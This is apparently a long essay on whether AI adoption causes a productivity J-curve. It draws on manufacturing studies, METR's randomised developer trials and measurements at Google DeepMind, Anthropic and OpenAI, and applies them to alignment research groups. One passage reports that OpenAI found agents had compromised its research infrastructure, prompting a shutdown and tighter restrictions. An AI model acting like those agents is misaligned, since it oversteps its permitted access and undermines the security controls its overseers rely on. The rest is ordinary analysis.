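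Even on the chosen assumption, correcting for uncounted investment does not explain the slowdown after 2004. The correction raises growth more before the slowdown than during it, so the slowdown grows from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points a year. The software J-curve had also not turned upwards by 2017, more than twenty years after the effect began. Measured productivity was further below its true level than it had been a decade earlier, because firms kept increasing their spending on software. If investment keeps accelerating, the recovery in measured productivity can be delayed for a very long time.

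Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI was already lowering measured growth. Economic growth from 2010 to 2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year slower than before the 2008 recession, a shortfall of about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. Uncounted investment would have had to be about three to four times that amount to explain the whole shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller. Their calculation doesn't establish whether firms actually made this investment.

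### Manufacturers that adopted AI

McElheran and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of a J-curve inside firms that adopted AI. They worked with the US Census Bureau on two datasets. One covers about 28,500 factories in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and includes their growth up to 2021. The AI they studied makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as spotting defects in photographs of finished goods. The surveys predate the spread of generative AI, which writes text and code.

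McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021, and few used much of it. Managers most often attributed this low use to cost or the lack of a suitable application. A factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so it is less likely that the results were lower because struggling factories were the ones that turned to AI.

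Better-run firms might still adopt AI more often, and in a simple comparison the effects of their good management would then look like effects of AI. To address this selection problem, McElheran and colleagues compared factories that were alike in many recorded respects, followed the same firms over time, and looked for a source of variation in AI use unrelated to expected gains. The table shows the estimated effect of using one standard deviation more AI, a typical gap between factories.

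| Comparison | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Factories with similar use of other data tools | 10% more value added |
| Factories also similar in computing, size and industry | Close to zero |
| Factories also similar in management, workforce, age and capital | 1.3% lower productivity |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower productivity |
| Factories whose AI use depended on having expertise | 44% lower productivity |

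The first row shows an apparent gain from AI in manufacturing, but it disappears once the comparison accounts for size and industry, and becomes a small loss once it accounts for capital.

The 44% estimate calls for more caution. It relies on an instrumental variable, something that should affect a factory's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what held back AI use. Factories whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower labour productivity. The method attributes the whole 6% to this small difference in AI use, then scales it up about twelvefold to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, which would also magnify any error in the comparison.

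The method has a plausible flaw. Only 12% of managers said they lacked AI expertise, and they may have been the ones who had looked into AI seriously. Such managers may also run better factories, which would then outperform the rest even if AI did no harm. McElheran and colleagues tested the method on job shops, which make small custom orders, and on firms with a single factory. In both groups, managers' answers about expertise had no clear link with AI use or productivity. This is evidence against the alternative explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

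The estimate also applies to only a small group of factories, the 3% or so of the sample that adopted AI only because expertise was no obstacle. They tended to have less digital data than average, so the AI may have had little to learn from. The figure has changed between versions of the study too. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives a loss of around 60 percentage points from an earlier version. McElheran and colleagues claimed causal evidence of a J-curve in their original abstract, but they say in their December 2025 version that the method is not meant to give definitive causal estimates. The losses of 1 to 2% are a safer guide to what a typical adopter experienced.

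The evidence for recovery is weaker than the evidence for the loss. Among firms that survived to 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8% more employment growth over the next four years, 0.5% more sales growth and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker. The earlier productivity loss was about 2%. The measures are not identical, but they suggest that the average adopter grew without regaining most of its lost productivity. Leaving out the firms that failed probably makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell when the net return becomes positive.

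The effect of AI on productivity depended heavily on a firm's age. In the comparison of the same firms over time, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI is 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(*age*), where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is roughly the proportional change in productivity. A five-year-old firm would gain about 3%, a 25-year-old firm would lose about 2%, and a 50-year-old firm would lose about 4%. The estimate turns from a gain to a loss at about thirteen years. The average firm in the sample was 25, so the estimate for very young firms is less certain, but it suggests that some adopters may have had no dip. Firms that aimed to enter new markets also lost less, and according to MIT Sloan the strongest gains went to firms that were already digitally mature.

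Older factories seem to have lost useful management practices. In those at least 25 years old, more AI led to less structured management, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this decline accounts for about half of the older factories' productivity loss. They also find that AI led factories to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and cut staff, and treat these changes as evidence that the fall in productivity was real.

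Some of the benefit appeared in factories that did not use AI themselves. Their labour productivity was about 40% higher when other factories in the same firm used it. That estimate relies on the same answers about expertise, so its size is doubtful too. If the effect is positive, a firm that judged AI only by the factories that installed it would underestimate its value.

### What the success stories leave out

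Historians study electricity and computers because both eventually paid off. But to learn anything from a slow start, one also has to know how often failures start slowly. Suppose that 20 of 100 new technologies eventually pay off, and that 16 of those 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures start slowly. Somebody who studied only the successes would find that 80% of them started slowly, and might take a slow start as an encouraging sign. But of all 88 technologies that started slowly, only 16, or 18%, paid off, which is slightly below the 20% rate for all 100.

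David and Wright think the history of electricity shows that it was too early in the 1990s to be disappointed with computers. They deny that this history shows that productivity must eventually surge, or that computers would spread along the same path. Similarly, an alignment team with poor results after six months can cite electricity as a reason not to give up yet, but it needs other evidence to expect an improvement.

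The slow years can also mean either that users haven't adapted to a technology that works or that the technology is still poor, and national statistics look much the same in both cases. Users gain by reorganising early in the first case, but the effort may be wasted in the second. For example, an owner who built a large all-electric factory in 1890 would probably have paid more for power than a rival with a steam engine.

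Some users benefited from electricity immediately. Printers, clothing makers and textile mills valued its cleanliness and steady speed, and by 1889 printing and publishing firms had more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing. By 1891, businesses that needed only a little power usually found electricity cheaper than steam. These users could benefit without putting up a new building. The length of the lag seems to depend less on the technology than on how much of their existing setup users have to change, so it can differ between two users who adopt the same technology in the same year.

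### How a research group differs from a factory

David's main reason for electricity's long delay, the cost of abandoning equipment that still worked, hardly applies to alignment groups. They have no buildings to replace, their tools are mostly software, and they can copy a working agent harness from another group at almost no cost, much as British factories copied American methods. Many groups are also young, and the manufacturing study suggests that young organisations lose little or nothing when they adopt AI. Like Atkeson and Kehoe's argument about know-how, this points to a short lag, probably months rather than many years.

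But a research group can easily repeat what the Taftville mill did if it hands its experiments to agents and changes nothing else. Suppose ten researchers discuss every plan and result at one weekly meeting. An experiment that agents finish overnight may then wait six days for a decision about what to do next, and adding more agents would not shorten the wait. The group would have to let each project move at its own pace and agree in advance which decisions need a person. It would not have to build anything, but the researchers would have to work out which decisions are safe to delegate, and they can't learn that from a copied harness.

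The experience of older factories also suggests that even a young research group might lose useful habits when it adopts AI. For example, junior researchers may routinely read raw transcripts from their experiments and show odd ones to colleagues. If agents start writing the summaries, this habit could disappear without anyone deciding to end it, and the errors it used to catch could be missed.

The kind of work matters too. In the manufacturing study, factories with a steady flow of a few products had smaller losses than average, and job shops had little use for AI because each order was different. Many alignment studies are closer to custom orders. This limitation may not carry over to today's agents, because predictive AI needed many similar cases to learn from, while agents can attempt an unfamiliar experiment without them, although somebody still has to check the result.

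Alignment research differs from manufacturing most in having no market price. A factory owner who rearranged the machines badly saw costs rise and could lose customers to competitors. McElheran and colleagues could detect a loss of 1 or 2% because factories report what they produce in dollars. Nobody buys an alignment group's studies, so the group could become 20% less productive without any figure showing it, and it would not lose customers to a group with better methods. Competition eventually pushed factories towards better layouts. Without that pressure, a research group could keep a bad arrangement indefinitely, and the later rise in productivity might never come.

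One of the factory measures, the stock of half-finished goods, doesn't need a price. That stock grew when manufacturers adopted AI. The equivalent in research is the backlog of unreviewed results, and a growing backlog is one sign of a false boom. A shrinking backlog is harder to interpret, because the group may have learned to review results efficiently or reviewers may have stopped reading them closely.

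## Controlled trials of AI-assisted technical work

Factories that adopt AI may differ from those that don't in ways that surveys don't record. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns AI use to people or tasks, so such differences even out on average. METR has run two such trials with experienced programmers. AI slowed them down in the first, in early 2025, and seems to have sped them up in the second, which began in August 2025. The J-curve predicts a loss followed by a gain, but better models would produce the same sequence without any learning or investment.

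### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects, which were typically ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models that were then among the best available. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

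The tasks were listed before random assignment, so AI could not improve the result by making code longer or by splitting one job into three. Many earlier studies gave people artificial exercises or counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can increase in those ways. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one of the largest of these studies, a trial with 4,867 developers at several companies, and puts the average gain at 26%, mostly among junior staff. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 23 studies and finds a moderate average gain, which tends to be larger in controlled experiments than in open-source projects and companies.

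Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + error

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. Including *F* corrects for task difficulty. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average before this correction, but by chance developers had expected them to take longer even without AI. After the correction, allowing AI increased the time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speed-up factor of 0.84.

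Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were big and complicated. The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up the output. Finally, the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code has to stay because old data depends on it. The trial was too small to establish how much any one of these causes mattered.

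Some of these causes probably apply less to alignment research. A researcher who writes a short new program for each experiment doesn't have five years' familiarity with it, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects. But unwritten knowledge could matter just as much in alignment research, for example if only the people who built a test know which of its questions are faulty.

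The developers may also have been slower because they were still learning, as the J-curve would suggest. Only 44% had used Cursor before. But the results are evidence against a dip that a few weeks of practice would end. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks hardly changed the result, and the slowdown was about the same for people with anything up to 50 hours of Cursor experience. One developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which looked like a late payoff. Then a second developer corrected an earlier survey answer and turned out to have had over 100 hours. Adding that developer moved the estimate for the most experienced group from about 25% faster to about zero. These results don't show whether a year of practice would have helped.

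### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers didn't notice that they were slower. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting an average cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was mainly about AI. They may have mistaken ease for speed, since some said that working with AI took less effort and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

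A research group in the same position could become less productive while its members sincerely reported large gains. The size of the gap between reported and measured productivity is uncertain, because this study had only 16 participants and, according to METR (2026), is the only one to have compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The figures differ partly because people take on new tasks that AI makes quick to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR therefore separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value.

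Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on four analyses. AI cuts each analysis from ten hours to eight, and the researcher spends the eight hours saved on charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The speed-up on the old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25. The whole week's work would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the overall speed-up is 120/40, or 3. If the charts are as valuable as half an analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by an eighth. All three figures are correct, but a researcher asked only about speed will probably give the largest.

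The respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and reported a twofold gain for March 2026, with no dip. But the developers in the first trial were working around March 2025, and they would have reported a gain too, so memories of steady improvement can't rule out an early loss. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing about the trial.

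### The second trial and its missing control group

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then, many developers had started using agents. The table compares the results.

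| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers the data "very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none.

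METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took, because an hour spent on one task while an agent worked on another could count toward either.

The trial probably understated the speed-up, because the refusals and withheld tasks removed the cases where people expected AI to help most. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% gain overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD reached a figure of about 20% by assuming that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. That figure is only an illustration and can't correct for the missing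 data, since nobody observed those tasks. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this way of measuring the effect has become unreliable.

### Was it a J-curve?

The speed-up from AI rose by a factor of about 1.45, from 0.84 for all 16 original developers to 1.22 for the ten who returned. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups differ. If the six who left had been slowed down most, the improvement among the other ten was smaller.

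Better models alone could account for a change of this size. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the models were assigned at random, more practised users could explain the difference only if chance put more of them in the Fable 5 group. The pilot used newer models than either developer trial and covered a single task with a clear score, but it shows that a change of model can make a large difference.

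Practice could also explain the improvement. The returning developers had several more months to learn, and they gained more than the new recruits did, even though the recruits' projects were the kind where AI should help more. But this is weak evidence of a learning effect, because the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely and the recruits may have had just as much practice elsewhere.

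A change in the sample could also create an apparent improvement if the developers who returned had gained more from AI all along. The missing tasks would have the opposite effect, hiding part of a real gain. Becker and colleagues also raised the possibility, in the first trial, that programmers who use AI all the time may get worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes ten hours with AI in both years, but nine hours without AI in the first year and eleven in the second. The speed-up rises from 0.9 to 1.1 even though nobody has become faster with AI.

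Finally, two trials can differ because they involve different people, projects and tasks. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much repeated trials would vary if their average effects differed as much as those of medical and economic trials do. Even with no progress in AI, 95% of results would fall between 55% less time and 193% more. The range depends on that assumption, but it suggests the difference between METR's two trials is unremarkable.

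The results provide little support for a J-curve because they would look much the same without one. Better models seem the most likely main cause, since the first trial showed no sign of learning over dozens of hours and changing the model had a large effect in the later pilot. Neither trial measured investment in tools or workflows, which is the source of the delay in the economic theory.

### Separating practice from better models

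A trial could separate the effect of user experience from the effect of better models by keeping an older model available while its users gain experience. Researchers would recruit people new to agents and have a random half practise with the older model for six months while the other half wait. Both halves would then do tasks from the same pool and be randomly assigned to use the older model, a newer one or no AI. The hypothetical results below are average hours per task, and a task takes ten hours without AI.

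| Experience | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| New to agents | 12 | 8 |
| Six months of practice | 9 | 6 |

Someone watching ordinary users over those six months would see the time fall from 12 hours to 6 but couldn't tell why. In the table, the newer model saves a beginner four hours, and practice with the older model saves three. Together they save six hours instead of seven because the newer model leaves less to learn. With the older model, people start out slower than they were without AI and end up faster, which is a genuine learning dip. If practice made no difference with either model, people would still take 12 hours with the older model and 8 with the newer one after six months, and the whole gain would come from the newer model.

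Recruiting the waiting group is the difficult part, because developers in the second trial's pool would be unlikely to give up agents for six months. METR's pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone AI, but without a comparison group working without AI, it can't show a dip in productivity. People who are 1.8 times as fast with one model as with an older one could still be slower than without AI, if the older model had slowed them down enough. Multiplying the pilot's 1.8 by an earlier trial's estimate of speed with AI relative to speed without it would solve this only if both trials used the same kinds of task and users.

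*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper alternative. Engineers would do a fixed set of about 50 tasks with each new model, switching tasks between rounds so that nobody repeats one. At an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in AI research. The baseline would be an estimate of how long a programmer without AI would have needed in 2022. This keeps the baseline from drifting as people lose practice at working without AI, but any error in the estimate affects every later result.

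METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade developers to work without AI for a few days. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. As an alternative to trials, METR has analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains.

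Most studies that follow people for longer do not use random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tracks the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code, and notes that earlier studies offer only snapshots. *Evolving with AI* (2026) finds that the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But participants chose whether to use AI, and the amount people type is a poor measure of how much they get done. In long studies of ordinary work, users gain practice while their models improve, so even perfect records of output wouldn't separate the two effects.

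### The team costs that a task trial misses

METR's developer trials timed developers only while they worked on their tasks, so the Cursor training that METR gave them at the start of the first trial did not count. If a developer wrote automatic tests between tasks so that agents could check their own code, that time would not count either. If the developer wrote them during an AI task, all of the time would count toward that one task. The tests may later speed up work done without AI too, which would shrink the measured difference, because a trial in which each person alternates between working with and without AI cancels out whatever affects both conditions.

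Written instructions for agents are a simple example of such an investment. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links instruction files, which teams store alongside their code, to a smaller loss of code quality after a project adopts agents. Earlier research that it cites found average increases of 30% in code warnings and 41% in complexity. Someone has to write and update the instructions, but a trial that compares tasks within a single project would not detect that effort or most of the benefit.

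The first trial also left out the time other people spent reviewing the developers' code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30%, but the number of finished pieces of work rose by at most 12% and possibly not at all. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. In another study, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI users increased coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software.

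A task trial can therefore accurately measure a gain on every task while the team's overall productivity dips. This happens if building tools and checking results take more hours than agents save on the tasks, as in the extended version of Amdahl's law.

To measure such a dip, researchers would have to assign whole teams to adopt agents at different times, count everyone's hours from the first day of preparation, and have outsiders judge the results without knowing which teams used agents. They would need many comparable teams, because one team's output can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to agents. Alignment research probably has too few teams for such a trial to detect anything but a very large effect.

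## Measurements inside AI companies

A controlled trial of whole research teams would be very hard to run, so the best evidence about them comes from records that AI companies keep anyway. In autumn 2026, detailed figures appeared for three companies. Google DeepMind published its own in October with its safety and security report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI also measured itself, in September and again in November. The main source for Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company.

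| Company | Who measured | What they counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The company | Code written by AI, code changes that needed a person, capability scores | Up to October 2026 |
| Anthropic | METR, using company data | Capability scores, computing power for training, headcount, AI use, about 15 interviews | March 2024 to October 2026 |
| OpenAI | The company | Agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments, capability scores | Mostly 2026 |

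All three used a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Google found no significant speed-up in its progress, while METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research meaningfully, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

### More code at the same pace

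Google's figures most closely match Solow's remark about computers. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but its capability index kept rising at the same steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Both the early years of a delayed payoff and a permanent bottleneck, where ideas or computing power limit progress and extra code makes little difference, would look like this. Productivity can also fall while an index rises steadily. If an index rises by 10 points every year but the lab spends 30% more this year than last year, progress per dollar falls by 23%. It might have fallen without AI too, because later improvements are often harder to find. To identify a dip caused by AI, one would need to know how fast the index would have risen with the same spending and no AI.

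A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be right, since AI may have kept the index on its trend while other sources of progress weakened, or it may have started to help more after Google took its measurements. Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. If some of that investment went into reorganising research around agents, part of the jump was a late payoff from AI.

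At OpenAI, heavy use of agents may be too recent to have affected the results much. ChatGPT remained the staff's default AI tool for the first few months after the company released Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But an improvement an agent finds in August still has to go through larger tests and a full training run before it can raise a model's score. That delay would exist even if everybody used agents perfectly from the first day, so it isn't evidence of a J-curve.

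The extra agent time is expensive. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. In November, the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Output per researcher could therefore rise while output per dollar falls.

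Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The time this saves depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose a person would need three hours for each of 100 tasks. Agents get 46 right, and the person checks all 100 results and redoes the other 54. If each check takes half an hour, the person spends 212 hours instead of 300, a speed-up of 1.4. If each check takes an hour and a half, the person spends 312 hours, more than without the agents. The agents save time only if a check takes less than 46% as long as the task. That is probably easy to achieve for a program with good tests, and much harder for an experiment meant to show whether a model is honest.

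The agents' success also varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced in August.

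### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts the code each person contributed per quarter from 2021 to mid-2026. The amount was constant until the end of 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic describes no dip, but it does describe a flat stretch that lasted well after chatbots could write code. It says the climb began when its model Claude could run code itself, instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. On that account, the tool's limits were the main obstacle in the flat years, though the stretch might look like a lag. The price of electricity was a similar obstacle for large factories when it still cost more than steam.

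Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) estimated how large the real gain could be. If each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

In one such model, research output equals the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of everything else. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, then gives only √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, and the assumption that each line is as useful as before looks doubtful.

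In a reply to Kwa, one reader described testing more product ideas than before, at lower cost, and finding good ones "about as often". If that means the same proportion of ideas turn out well, progress has sped up along with the testing. If it means the same number of good ideas each month, the extra code hasn't sped up progress. A company that measured only how much code it produced couldn't tell which was happening.

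### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. In one early survey, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean above three. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan reacted to these figures with disbelief. Staff later put the gain from a newer model, Mythos Preview, at about four times. Redwood Research noted that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally well off without any AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood thought this equivalence very unlikely.

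The reported gains grew from one survey to the next, but METR's first trial showed that people can report a gain even when AI is slowing them down. The surveys also had more basic faults. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company had treated one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but relied on other evidence.

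In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests. In the private version of Anthropic's report, the central estimate was just under 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

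The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it affected how the public understood the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, and thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

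An estimate for a single summer can't show a dip in productivity, because that requires estimates from at least two points in time. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of around 1.4 at the start of 2026, and by about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. It attributes the increase to practice, better tools and changed workflows as well as better models. These are one observer's guesses, but if they are roughly right, complementary investment was already raising productivity within months.

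### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's main estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement is a doubling, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

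This could be the rising part of a J-curve. METR says its estimate may be too high if progress in the earlier period was unusually slow, which is how a J-curve would begin. For example, suppose Anthropic's index would have risen by 10 points a year without AI, but learning to use AI first cuts this to 8, and AI later raises it to 16. METR's method would show that progress had doubled, when it was only 1.6 times what it would have been without AI. METR's figure could just as easily understate AI's total effect, since AI may already have been adding to progress before October 2025.

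Progress across the industry did not slow at the time. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's comparison period starts. That doesn't rule out a dip inside Anthropic, but nothing in the published figures indicates one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. So the pace of progress can nearly double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

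METR therefore had to judge how much of Anthropic's more recent acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, each year now brings an extra year's worth of progress, of which AI would account for 0.8 years and other causes for 0.2. METR considers this split very uncertain and thinks that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

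Readers can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help competitors. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A dip would be more likely to appear in this material than in the scores of finished models. Even researchers who saw this evidence might not have agreed on whether there was a dip, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

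The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Progress on the index could therefore double while progress on the less well-defined parts of research changed much less.

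A lag could also help explain why Google and Anthropic got such different results. If Google reorganised its research around agents later, its steady index in 2026 might correspond to Anthropic's before October 2025. But the companies use different models and indexes, and Google may have a bottleneck that Anthropic doesn't. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

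### The dip at OpenAI

The clearest fall in any of the companies' figures is in the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service this training relied on. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Computing use dropped sharply while teams adapted their workflows to the restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

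A security failure caused this dip, which was in an input to research, but it partly resembles the dips in the economic theory. OpenAI needed the new safeguards because it used agents, and the safeguards should remain useful, so the weeks that teams spent adapting look like complementary investment. The timing differs from the usual J-curve because the dip came after agents were already doing a great deal of work. A research group that adopts agents smoothly could also have its dip a year later, when something goes wrong and it has to build the controls it had skipped.

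On 7 August, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%, so the total would barely reflect the large disruption to work on Astra-class models.

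Even in that month, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking the figure in January 2025. But a monthly average can hide two weeks of low output, and the company had far more computing power than a year earlier. The average also leaves out people who ran no experiments. Suppose 100 researchers run ten experiments each in one month. The next month, new restrictions stop 40 of them from running any, and the other 60 run 12 each. Experiments per active experimenter rise by 20%, but the total falls from 1,000 to 720.

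### How a company total can hide a dip

Computing power, staff numbers and the models all changed while these companies were adopting agents. Suppose that in one quarter, adopting agents makes researchers 15% less productive, while the company increases its research staff by 10% and extra computing power raises each researcher's output by 10%. Total output becomes 0.85 × 1.1 × 1.1 of its earlier level, a rise of about 3%. Without the loss from adoption, it would have risen by 21%.

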